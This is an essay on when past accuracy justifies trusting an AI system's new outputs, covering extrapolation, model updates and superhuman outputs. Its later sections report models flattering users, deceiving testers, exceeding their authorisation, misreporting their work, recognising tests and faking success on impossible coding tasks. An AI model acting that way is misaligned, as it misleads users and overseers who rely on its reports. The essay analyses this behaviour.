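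Finding out how many errors reviewers miss is harder. One method is to have two people review the same answers separately. If one finds six errors, the other finds five, and three are on both lists, then the first reviewer caught three fifths of the second's errors. If she caught the same share of all errors, there are 6 ÷ 3/5, or 10, in total. But this assumes that the errors one reviewer misses are no harder for the other to find. On the hard work in the earlier example, both might find the same five obvious errors and miss the same 45 subtle ones. The method would then give a total of five errors instead of 50. The hospital could instead plant some answers it knows are wrong and count how many the reviewers catch, but that works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the model's own.

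## Interpolation and extrapolation in novel outputs

The hospital's 400 unchecked questions were about unusual combinations of drugs and illnesses, so many people would call the model's answers to them novel. A common rule of thumb is that a learned system is reliable when it interpolates, or answers between known cases, and unreliable when it extrapolates, or answers beyond them. The rule is hard to apply because a case can be novel in at least three senses:

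- It is outside the convex hull of the training points. The hull is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all, like the area inside a rubber band stretched around pins on a board. A point is inside the hull if it is a weighted average of training points.
- It is far from any training point.
- It is a new combination of known parts.

Suppose a model learned doses from patients aged 20 to 30 and 70 to 80. A patient aged 50 is within the overall age range but 20 years from the nearest training patient, while a patient aged 81 is outside the range but only a year from the nearest one. A patient aged 25 who takes two familiar drugs that no training patient took together is novel only in that combination.

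### Why nearly every new case is outside the hull

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun argue in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) that when data has more than about 100 dimensions, a new point is almost never inside the convex hull of the training data. A dimension is one of the numbers that describe a case, such as a patient's age or the brightness of a pixel.

Suppose 100 unrelated measurements describe each patient, and the training data cover 300 patients. The chance that a new patient has neither the highest nor the lowest value on a given measurement is 299/301. The chance that this holds for all 100 is (299/301)¹⁰⁰, or 51%, so about half of new patients have at least one value beyond the training range, which puts them outside the convex hull of the training data. Many others are outside it because of an unusual combination of values, such as being very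 light for their height.

Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem about points drawn uniformly at random from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the chance that a new point falls inside the hull of the training points tends to zero unless there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d of them. For d = 100, that is about 11 trillion points. Even a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 dimensions.

A new picture can be outside the hull of the training pictures even if real pictures vary in far fewer ways than their pixels could. Points on a circle, for example, vary only in angle, but a new point on the circle is always outside the polygon formed by the others. A network also converts pixels into more useful features and may interpolate between those. Balestriero and colleagues tested this with a trained network that describes each picture by 512 features. They picked some of the features at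 random and counted how many test pictures were inside the hull of the training pictures.

| Features used | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Small photographs (CIFAR) | Large photographs (ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 92% | 90% |
| 20 | 52% | 21% | 26% |
| 30 | 14% | 0% | 1% |

A user therefore can't use the hull to decide when to trust a model. The ResNet-50 networks described earlier did far worse on pixelated pictures than on ordinary ones, but practically every picture in both sets is probably outside the hull, so checking for that wouldn't have predicted the difference. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020), which proposed the hull as a test of whether a model is extrapolating, concedes that the test becomes useless when there are more dimensions than training cases.

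Balestriero and colleagues conclude that extrapolation in this sense need not be avoided, since successful models do it all the time. This doesn't mean that models cope well with cases very unlike their training data. *Over-parameterization* (2022) agrees that image classifiers work outside the hull, but calls the extent "significant yet limited". A new photograph may be only slightly outside the hull, so it seems more useful to ask how far outside a case is than whether it is outside at all.

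### Distance as a warning

Virani, Iyer and Yang (2020), in *Justification-Based Reliability in Machine Learning*, built a warning system that looks for training examples within a chosen radius of each new case. It measures distance on the raw input, the network's internal features or both. If all the examples it finds have the label the network predicts, it outputs "I know". If only some do, it outputs "I may know". If none do, or it finds no examples, it outputs "I don't know".

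If the radius is very small, the system never finds a neighbour and always reports "I don't know", and if it is very large, the system finds examples of every label and always reports "I may know". Virani and colleagues choose the radius that gives the most "I know" reports on a separate set of labelled cases. Always taking the nearest few examples would avoid choosing a radius, but then even a case unlike anything in the training data would have neighbours.

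This is a sensible precaution, but it depends on how distance is measured, since "4-year-old" and "40-year-old" differ by only one character. The precaution also treats all distant cases alike, although a model may be right about some and wrong about others.

### A dose curve inside and outside its range

Phenytoin, a drug for epilepsy, shows how two models can do equally well on the data and differ beyond them. Liver enzymes remove the drug from the blood, but they can only work so fast. Suppose a patient's enzymes can remove at most 500 mg a day, and the steady level in the blood, in mg per litre, is

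C = 5R/(500 − R),

where R is the daily dose in mg. (The numbers are invented but realistic.) A developer who doesn't know this formula measures the level at 100, 200 and 300 mg and fits a smooth curve exactly through the three points. With u = R/100, the curve is C = 1.25 + 1.042(u² − u).

| Daily dose | True level | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 150 mg | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| 250 mg | 5.0 | 5.2 |
| 400 mg | 20.0 | 13.8 |
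| 450 mg | 45.0 | 17.7 |
| 500 mg | Keeps rising | 22.1 |

Between 100 and 300 mg, the curve's predictions are always close to the true level. At 450 mg, it predicts a level within the usual target range of 10 to 20, but the true level would be toxic. No one could detect this error from the three measurements, because the true formula and the fitted curve both pass through them exactly.

At 450 mg, the formula predicts the right level and the curve doesn't, although the dose is equally far from the data for both models. The formula works because it describes how the enzymes fill up, and they keep filling up in the same way above 300 mg. It can also fail at a dose the developer has already measured. If the patient starts taking another drug that doubles the enzymes' capacity, the level at 200 mg falls from 3.3 to 1.25, and both models are wrong. We therefore need to know whether the regularity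 a model relies on still holds in the new case, which we can't determine from its distance from the data alone.

### Forecasting storms stronger than any in training

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test on a weather model in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They retrained FourCastNet, a neural network that predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead and then repeats the step. A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but so rare that the training data contain no examples of it.

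The researchers created gray swans by removing strong storms from the weather records for 1979 to 2015. Stronger storms have lower pressure at their centre, so one version of the training data left out every moment when the air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This removed a quarter of the data, and roughly excluded tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5. Another version left out the same amount at random but kept the strong storms. The researchers trained five networks on each of five versions and tested them on 20 storms of about Category 5 from 2018 to 2023, with pressures below 970 hPa.

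For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all the forecasts by networks trained on strong storms fell below 970 hPa, while those by networks trained without them stayed above 980 hPa for the whole five days. Across the 20 storms, no forecast by the networks trained without strong storms matched the actual lowest pressure. When the researchers started these networks from a storm that was already very strong, they predicted that it would weaken.

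The networks that failed to predict Category 5 storms were as good as the others at forecasting global weather, weaker storms and even the paths of strong storms. A forecaster who looked only at the usual scores could not have told the two groups apart. Having less training data doesn't explain the failure, because networks trained without a random quarter of the data forecast the strong storms about as well as those trained on all of it.

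The training data for the networks that failed included many storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa. Those storms get their energy from temperature differences between air masses, while tropical cyclones get it from heat released by condensing water. Sun and colleagues think this is why training on low pressures in one kind of storm didn't help the networks predict them in the other.

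Training on strong storms in another ocean did help. Networks trained without strong cyclones in the Western Pacific, but with those in the North Atlantic and elsewhere, predicted that every Western Pacific test storm would intensify, and many of their forecasts went well below 970 hPa. On 3 of the 13 storms there, they did about as well as networks trained on everything. Training on strong cyclones from other oceans also helped in the North Atlantic. Neither pressure nor location was a good measure of novelty here, because the networks transferred what they had learned about how the storms worked. Storms outside the tropics did not help despite their similarly low pressures, while cyclones in other oceans did.

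That doesn't mean the networks had learned the physics. Within about 200 km of a storm's centre, forecasts from even the networks trained on all the data violated a basic balance between wind and pressure. The orbit network had similarly predicted positions without learning Newton's law.

Sun and colleagues tested only one design, chosen partly because it took little compute to train, though they expect other AI weather models to have the same limitation. The test was also severe, because the networks had to extrapolate from Categories 1 and 2 to Category 5, which may be a bigger jump than a real record-breaking storm would require.

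Later results are mixed. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) evaluated three newer models on 178 tropical cyclones. The two in operational use outperformed a leading physics-based forecasting system by a wider margin near cyclones than globally. However, the study tested finished models and didn't repeat the experiment of removing strong storms from training. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that another AI model, Pangu-Weather, predicted cyclone tracks better than physics-based models overall but worse for the rare storms that turn suddenly. A later paper by Sun and other colleagues, listed in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026), studies Dubai's unprecedented rain of 2024 as a case of transfer from one region to another.

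### Placing drug molecules in proteins

Most drugs are ligands, small molecules that attach to a protein, usually in a pocket on its surface. Cofolding programs such as AlphaFold3 predict the shape of the protein and the position of the ligand together. In *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (2026), Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues tested four such programs on 2,600 structures released after the cutoff for the programs' training data. For each structure, they found the most similar training example and scored the similarity from 0 to 100, based on how closely the pockets matched and how much the ligands overlapped in shape, position and chemical features.

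All four programs did worse as similarity fell. In the least similar group (scores of 0 to 20), AlphaFold3 succeeded 23.3% of the time, according to the trade magazine Clinical Laboratory International. This group has only 76 structures in the version of the benchmark described by Polaris' *Runs N' Poses*. If the 23.3% is based on about that many structures, its 95% confidence interval is roughly 16% to 34%.

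Škrinjar and colleagues checked whether unfamiliar structures were simply harder by also running a conventional program that calculates physical fit. Given the protein's true shape and the location of the pocket, the program did about equally well at every level of similarity, which suggests that the unfamiliar cases were not harder in themselves. They also tried a crude method that copied the ligand's position from the most similar training example, and it did nearly as well as AlphaFold3 on familiar cases.

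About 75% of the ligands in the test had similarity scores above 50, as did 87% of the structures in an older, widely used benchmark. A high average on such a benchmark therefore mainly shows success on familiar cases, but a company looking for a new kind of drug cares more about unfamiliar ones. Boltz-2 had over 25,000 more training structures than its predecessor, which made more of the test cases familiar to it, but it did no better on those that remained unfamiliar.

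The programs sometimes failed on cases similar to their training data. In one example, they all gave part of a ligand the wrong handedness (a molecule and its mirror image can act differently in the body), perhaps because they were copying a similar training example. They also succeeded on some unfamiliar cases, and did better on ligands with more than 100 close relatives in the training data, even in unfamiliar pockets. They usually found the right pocket, and their errors came in placing the ligand inside it.

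*Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (Kim, Correy and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the link between accuracy and similarity to training data. The study used 489 unpublished structures of ligands attached to one protein of the virus that causes Covid. AlphaFold3 and Chai-1 placed about 70% of the ligands correctly, compared with 40% for a conventional program. AlphaFold3's errors were not meaningfully related to a ligand's similarity to those in its training data.

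The two studies measured different kinds of novelty. Kim and colleagues compared only the ligands, all of which went into the same pocket of the same protein. Up to 326 structures of that protein with other ligands were public before the programs' training data ended, so only the ligands were new. The same few types of contact held most of them in place. When the pocket itself changed shape, AlphaFold3 did badly, predicting 4 of 19 cases of one rearrangement and none of 20 cases of another.

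Newer programs may narrow the gap. Scientific American reports that IsoDDE, a proprietary program from the drug-discovery company Isomorphic Labs, succeeded on 50% of the least similar group. The figure comes from the company's own report, *Accurate Predictions of Novel Biomolecular Interactions with IsoDDE* (2026), and according to the magazine, outside scientists can only guess how to match the program. Walters, in *We Still Haven’t Found What We’re Looking For*, finds that two other recent programs still perform poorly on structures unlike their training data.

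### Known procedures in a new form

Language models often face new combinations of familiar parts. Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, trained small models to work out the shortest time needed for a job, such as cooking a dish, when some steps can happen at once. They presented the same problems in ordinary language, as a network of linked steps, and as computer code. The calculation was identical in all three forms, and the models could already read each one. But training on networks or code alone did not reliably improve their answers to problems written in ordinary language.

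A model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 78.2% of the language problems after training first on networks and then on ordinary language, compared with 69.8% after the same amount of training on language alone. With the order reversed, it solved 43.1%. Training on networks helped only when training on language followed it. Lin and colleagues did not train larger models, because those already did reasonably well on the task, so the result may not apply to them.

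### New proofs from old methods

Mathematics is a harder case, because a proof can be new even if every step in it is familiar. In September 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, released FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 open problems named after the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of them, or 3% (95% confidence interval about 0.4% to 10%), in a run with a fixed budget. This result is more significant than 3% on an exam would be, because no one had solved these problems before.

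A model can solve an open problem without inventing a method. Some of the problems posed by Paul Erdős were open mainly because few people had worked on them, and others were listed as open although they had already been solved. In October 2025, OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had solved several. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, replied that the model had found existing papers he didn't know about. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026) reports that Google's model dealt with 13 problems listed as open, 8 of them by finding solutions already in the literature. The mathematician Terence Tao has said that AI's early successes on the list were mostly on the easier problems, where standard techniques are enough.

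These judgements concern models earlier than GPT-6 Astra, and mathematicians now have far more to assess, including 722 manuscripts that OpenAI published in October 2026. Even if they find that nearly all the successful proofs recombine known methods, it would still be disputable what we could infer about problems that seem to need a new method.

One view is that it would tell us a lot, because people can often tell a new combination from a new method only afterwards. In 2008, Zeev Dvir solved a well-known problem in a few pages using polynomials, a tool long familiar in neighbouring fields. Larry Guth and Nets Katz soon used polynomials to nearly settle one of Erdős's most famous problems, about the distances between points in a plane. Mathematicians now call this approach "the polynomial method". There is also plenty left to combine, since a thousand known techniques can form about 166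 million groups of three, far more than people could ever try.

The opposing view is that some problems are beyond any combination of known methods. The ancient Greeks could draw regular polygons with 3, 4, 5 and 6 sides using only a ruler and compass, but not one with 7. In 1796, Carl Friedrich Gauss showed that the same tools can produce a regular polygon with 17 sides, and in 1837 Pierre Wantzel proved that they can never produce one with 7. If the number of sides is an odd prime, the polygon can be drawn only if that number is one more than a power of 2, which is true of 3, 5 and 17 but not of 7. Distance from the solved cases would have wrongly suggested that 7 was much easier than 17.

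A record of success can also make the remaining problems look easier than they are. Suppose known methods can solve 20 of 100 open problems, and a model solves 15 of those and none of the rest. Its success rate is 15%, but known methods can solve only 5 of the 85 problems left, or about 6%. The model's record becomes a worse guide to the remaining problems as it solves more of those that known methods can solve.

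The first view seems right about problems that few people have tried, and the second about those where someone has proved that a whole family of methods must fail. For most problems in between, nobody knows in advance which view applies. A mathematician can still let the model try, because she can check any proof it produces and a failed attempt uses only time and computing power. The doctor asking about an untested drug combination has no proof to check, so she needs evidence that the two drugs act together in the way the model's answer requires.

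## Changes between versions and the ownership of a track record

Even with good evidence about the two drugs, the doctor would not know whether the model she is asking is the one the hospital tested. Suppose staff have checked 1,000 of the model's answers over a year, and the supplier then replaces it overnight under the same name. Strictly speaking, the identity premise is now false, and the hospital has to work out how much the change matters.

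### What counts as the system

A language model's answer depends on its weights, the parameters set by training, and on the supplier's standing instructions, which users rarely see. It also depends on any tools the model can use, such as a search engine, and on the harness, the surrounding software that determines what the model sees and can remember.

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3, its benchmark of simple computer games. The games come without instructions, and a model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's model and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these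 scores, among others:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning than with the Standard harness at maximum effort, even though the weights were the same throughout.

OpenAI had noticed the effect two months earlier with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed both settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in the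 higher figure, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support the same conclusion.

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare different developers' models on equal terms, but a user needs the figure for the set-up she will have. OpenAI says ChatGPT uses both settings it changed, but a hospital that buys Astra inside another company's software can't assume that the software uses them too.

Changing a tool can also turn right answers wrong. *RAGFlip* (2026) studied systems that search for relevant passages and then have a language model answer from them. In one test set, the old keyword search had put a useful passage in its first ten results for 6,484 questions. BGE, a newer search program, lost the useful passages for 143 of these. The language model had already been wrong on 119 of the 143, so the loss made no difference there. It had been right on the other 24 with the old search, and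 it got all of them wrong with BGE.

A system's track record still applies after a change if the change doesn't affect accuracy on the task in question. A new colour scheme, for example, doesn't invalidate a year of checking. A new search program may matter a great deal for a question about a rare drug but not for a sum. Deciding whether the record still applies takes the same kind of judgement as deciding whether two tasks are alike.

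### Negative flips

A negative flip is a case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. Suppose the hospital puts the same 1,000 questions to both versions. Accuracy rises from 90% to 93%, but 4% of the answers go from right to wrong.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 70 | 30 | 100 |
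| Total | 930 | 70 | 1,000 |

The new version corrects 70 of the old errors and adds 40, so more than half of its 70 errors are on questions that the hospital had seen the model answer correctly. You can't tell this from the two accuracy figures, which are compatible with any number of negative flips from 0 to 70.

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for flips in six updates of small open models, including Llama and Qwen. Average accuracy rose in all six, by between 4 and 29 percentage points. But in the update from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, the answer to a question about the loudest animal on Earth changed from the blue whale, which the test counted as right, to the howler monkey. Among the problems they analysed from a set of 164 programming problems, each older version had solved between 43 and 125, and its replacement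 failed on 10 to 17 of those.

For the five updates within a model generation or to the next comparable one, the old version's lack of confidence predicted flips fairly well on multiple-choice questions, with an AUC of 0.74 to 0.84 on the main test. On the programming problems the AUC was only 0.44 to 0.64, not far from guessing. A user therefore can't protect herself just by rechecking the questions on which the old version had low confidence. The models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters and did not use a reasoning mode, so the rates may differ for today's leading systems.

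*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) says that updates to image classifiers are most likely to turn right answers into wrong ones when developers add new categories. The additions slightly shift the boundaries between the old categories, which can be enough to overturn even a confident right answer.

### Why a better model can make its users do worse

People who work with a system for long enough learn when to overrule it. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues imagine a doctor whose program predicts with 95% accuracy whether patients will be readmitted to hospital. After a year, she has learned that she can trust its predictions for elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. She doesn't know about the change, so she may start making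 wrong decisions about them.

Bansal and colleagues tested the idea with paid online workers in a game. For each of 150 objects, a player could accept the recommendation of an AI called Marvin, or pass up the money and have the computer find the answer. Accepting earned 4 cents if Marvin was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so always accepting would earn nothing on average. But its errors followed a pattern that players could learn (it might fail on blue squares, for example). Halfway through, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85% for some players.

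Players did better after the update if it added no new errors, but if it did, they did worse than players whose Marvin never improved. Under the game's payments, a player who knows the old pattern accepts the 80 right answers in 100 objects and earns $3.20. In the extreme case where all 15 of the improved Marvin's errors are in new places, a player who keeps to the old pattern accepts 65 right answers and 15 wrong ones and earns 20 cents. Once she learns the new pattern, she can earn $3.40 per 100 objects. That is only 20 cents more than she earned before the update, so she needs a long time to make up her losses.

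Marvin's players had no expertise of their own, because the researchers had assigned the right answers at random. A pharmacist would notice some of the new errors herself, but she would be less likely to notice an error on a kind of question she had stopped checking years ago.

Developers can train a model to avoid new errors. Bansal and colleagues define an update's compatibility as the share of the old version's right answers that the new version also gets right, which is 860/900, or about 96%, in the hospital's example. Ordinary training minimises a loss L. They minimise

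L + λD

instead, where D is the loss on only those examples that the old version got right. The larger λ is, the more a new error costs compared with an old one. In their experiments with programs that predict reoffending, hospital deaths and unpaid loans, the first gains in compatibility cost little accuracy and later ones cost more. Without the extra term, compatibility was between 40% and 76%. That is very low, but the "old" programs had learned from 200 examples and the "new" ones from 5,000, which is a bigger change than most updates.

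### Update opacity

If the pharmacist learns that the new version gives a different dose from the old one, she will want to know why. Hatherley uses the term "update opacity" for cases where even experts can't explain why the current version's output differs from the previous version's for the same input. The usual techniques for explaining a model don't help much, because they describe only how the current version behaves. A supplier might report in its release notes that overall accuracy rose by three points, but that doesn't explain why this dose changed.

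The newer model is better overall, but when the two versions disagree, she has much less reason to prefer its answer than its overall accuracy of 93% suggests. In the hospital's example, exactly one version is right on 110 questions, and the new version is right on 70 of those, or 64%. If the hospital can keep both versions running, it would do better to look up the answer whenever they disagree. This would catch all 40 of the new errors, but it would still miss any mistake that both versions make in the same way.

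Hatherley points out that if a supplier updates each hospital's copy of a program on local data, the copies may give different diagnoses for the same symptoms on the same day, even though they look identical to a doctor who works at both hospitals. Each copy therefore has its own track record, and neither hospital can simply rely on the other's.

Hatherley considers the objection that this is a double standard, since human experts change their minds too. Early in the Covid pandemic, frequent and poorly explained changes to the advice on protective equipment confused doctors and made them distrust it. He replies that an expert can explain why her advice has changed, and that she affects far fewer decisions than a program that thousands of hospitals use. A language model can also generate reasons, but they aren't guaranteed to describe what changed in its weights.

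### Capability jumps

Flips affect questions that people were already asking, but a new version can also do tasks that nobody would have bothered to give the old one. When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5%. Less than six months later, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness. People widely compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two figures came from different harnesses. The fair comparison is between 7.8% and 62.7%, which is still a very large rise from one OpenAI model to a later one.

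ARC Prize calls this a "step-function change". Before the launch, it had expected even an AI that could finish the games to need many more actions than people. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of the levels.

A jump like this leaves users without a track record where they most need one. Suppose the pharmacist used the old version only for single doses because it lost track of anything longer. The new version writes convincing six-week treatment plans, so doctors start asking for them. Nobody has a collection of checked plans, because the old version's plans were too poor to be worth checking. Both the identity and likeness premises are now in doubt.

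Researchers disagree about whether such jumps are real. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which were absent in smaller language models but present in larger ones. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring, and that measures that gave partial credit often showed steady progress. For example, if a model must get all ten steps of a task right, and its accuracy on each step rises evenly from 60% to 77.5% to 95%, its success rate on the whole task rises from 0.6% to 7.8% to 60%. Those success rates happen to be close to the ARC-AGI-3 scores of three OpenAI models (0.4%, 7.8% and 62.7%), although ARC Prize does not score the games this way.

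Both sides can be right about this example. Someone who had measured single steps could have predicted the improvement. But a patient needs a treatment plan with no dangerous steps, so the rise from 0.6% to 60% is real for the pharmacist, and so are the new requests that follow it.

### Successors that were worse in some respect

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people and endorsed their doubts and impulsive plans, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI later said that its standard tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. Users could not have inferred from earlier versions' good behaviour what the new training would reward.

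OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a hard or impossible task will go beyond what its user has authorised. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards that OpenAI adds for customers, and GPT-6 Astra never did. In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, weeks before its planned release. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that it behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in tests, sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done, and tended to exceed its authorisation without asking. A user who had seen only the results for the two earlier models could easily have expected the improvement to continue.

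GPT-6.1 Astra also improved in at least one way. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less prone to "model laziness", such as giving up when a task became hard, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. The two changes may be connected, because a model that gives up less often has more chances to do something it shouldn't, but OpenAI has not said that they are.

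Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after it scrapped the earlier update. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's safety assessment, which found that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. The model also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes good test results weaker evidence of how it will behave in use.

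### Whether reliability rises with capability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 models released over 24 months, using them as agents that carry out tasks with tools. Accuracy rose much faster than reliability, and models from different leading developers had similar reliability scores. The overall reliability score averages how consistently an agent behaves on repeated attempts, how well it copes with rephrased instructions and faulty tools, and how closely its stated confidence matches its results.

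Part of the first measure is the average over all tasks of

(2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. Take two agents that are each right half the time. One always solves the same half of the tasks and always fails the rest, so it scores 1. The other has an even chance on every task and scores 0. When a user has seen the first agent succeed at a task, she can expect it to succeed at that task again. The second agent's success tells her very little about its next attempt, even though the version hasn't changed.

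The measure understates progress in one respect. An agent that never solves a task scores 1 for that task, and if a new version solves it half the time, the score drops to 0. Most users would still prefer the new version. The finding is a reason not to assume that a more accurate agent will also be more predictable, but it is not evidence that newer agents fail more often.

### How much a developer's record is worth

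A developer usually builds a new version from much of the same data, with similar methods and many of the same staff, so the old version's record should still help to predict which questions the new one will get right. In the hospital's example, the new version is right on 96% of the questions that the old version got right and on 70% of those it got wrong. The questions the old version is known to have got wrong are therefore the obvious ones to try first on the new version.

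A simple way to allow for an update is to count each old answer as a fraction of a new one. Suppose the pharmacist counts each of her 300 correct answers about adult doses as a tenth of a new answer. Together they count as 30, and the rule of three gives an upper bound on the error rate of 3/30, or 10%, instead of 1%. If she then checks 60 of the new version's answers and finds no errors, she has the equivalent of 90 correct answers and a bound of 3.3%, compared with 5% from the 60 new answers alone.

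The result depends on the fraction, and the best evidence for choosing it is how much the same developer's earlier updates changed. Each update counts as one case, no matter how many answers people checked. A run of ten harmless updates would still occur 5% of the time if the rate of harmful updates were as high as 26%. This calculation also assumes that the updates are draws from one population, which is less convincing when the developer has just changed its training methods or when the new version is far more capable than the last.

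How a developer handles bad versions is also part of its record. OpenAI caught the problems with GPT-6.1 Astra before release, which is some evidence that its tests had improved since it released the flattering version of GPT-4o. This is weaker evidence that OpenAI would catch problems it has no test for.

Versions trained on the same data can also have the same gaps. If six versions in a row have given correct adult doses, a pharmacist has good reason to expect the same from the seventh. But if the text they all trained on contains a mistake about premature babies, all seven may repeat it.

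## The hardest outputs of a superhuman system

If seven versions of a model repeat the same mistake about premature babies, a neonatal specialist can still find it. This safeguard is weaker with a superhuman system, one that does a given kind of task better than the best people, because some of its outputs exceed what any specialist can check directly. The argument that a track record is poor evidence about those outputs goes like this:

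1. People build a track record from outputs they can judge.
2. The most valuable outputs of a superhuman system are often ones they can't judge.
3. As tasks get harder, a system may make different kinds of error as well as more errors.
4. The track record may therefore contain nothing like the system's most valuable outputs.

People can judge many answers that they could not have found themselves. Factoring 8,633 by hand takes a while, but anyone can multiply 89 by 97 to check that they are its factors. The argument therefore applies to outputs that are hard to check, which aren't always hard to produce. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) call tasks with clear success criteria "crisp" and tasks without them "fuzzy". Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as saying whether a picture contains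 a bus. Bowkis and colleagues are worried about the fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

Valuable outputs aren't always hard to check. If a system designed a drug that cured a disease, chemists might not understand why it worked, but doctors would see their patients recover. The argument against relying on past accuracy is strongest when the result would come too late to be useful. Suppose a system calculates that a dam will survive the worst flood in a thousand years, and no engineer can follow the calculation. The flood would test the answer, but the town below the dam needs to know before it comes.

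Today's language models still seem to be worse than people at much of the work that is hardest to check. METR published its latest evaluations in November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. People could still tell that this work was poor, so the argument from difficulty applies mostly to future systems and to narrow fields where machines are already ahead.

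Some evidence suggests that difficulty changes the kind of error a model makes. A model that can't solve a coding task may admit it, or may disguise the failure as a success. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time by default and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Tasks with no solution are an extreme case, and the two figures measure different things. But someone who had only seen these models do tasks they could solve would have had little reason to expect either failure.

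### Extending the curve of accuracy against difficulty

A natural reply is that we can plot a system's accuracy against task difficulty and extend the curve. If accuracy falls slowly between one-hour and eight-hour tasks, perhaps we can estimate it for hundred-hour tasks without checking any of the system's work on them.

Suppose t is the number of hours a skilled person needs for a task. Here are two invented curves for the chance that a system succeeds:

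- Curve A: 1/(1 + √(t/128))
- Curve B: curve A multiplied by 1/(1 + (t/64)⁴)

| Length of task | Curve A | Curve B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% | 92% |
| 2 hours | 89% | 89% |
| 4 hours | 85% | 85% |
| 8 hours | 80% | 80% |
| 32 hours | 67% | 63% |
| 64 hours | 59% | 29% |
| 128 hours | 50% | 3% |

If people can only check tasks of up to eight hours, they can't tell which curve is right. The curves differ by just 0.02 percentage points at eight hours, so it would take millions of checked tasks to separate them. Curve B could describe a system that needs a second ability for long tasks, such as keeping a plan consistent over many days. That ability almost never fails on short tasks, so results from short tasks contain almost no information about it. The true curve could also lie above both if long tasks give the system more chances to notice and correct its mistakes.

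The curve can't show that the same thing limits the system at every length. Extending it is reasonable if we have other evidence of that, as we had for the phenytoin formula.

### METR's time horizon and its ceiling

METR has the best-known real curve of this sort. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it explains that for most of its software tasks it pays skilled professionals to attempt them and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has an AI model try each task several times, and fits a curve of the form

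p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time and β controls how steeply the curve falls. The number h is the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task at which the curve predicts success half the time. Curve A has this form, with h = 128 hours and β = ½. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model can work on its own.

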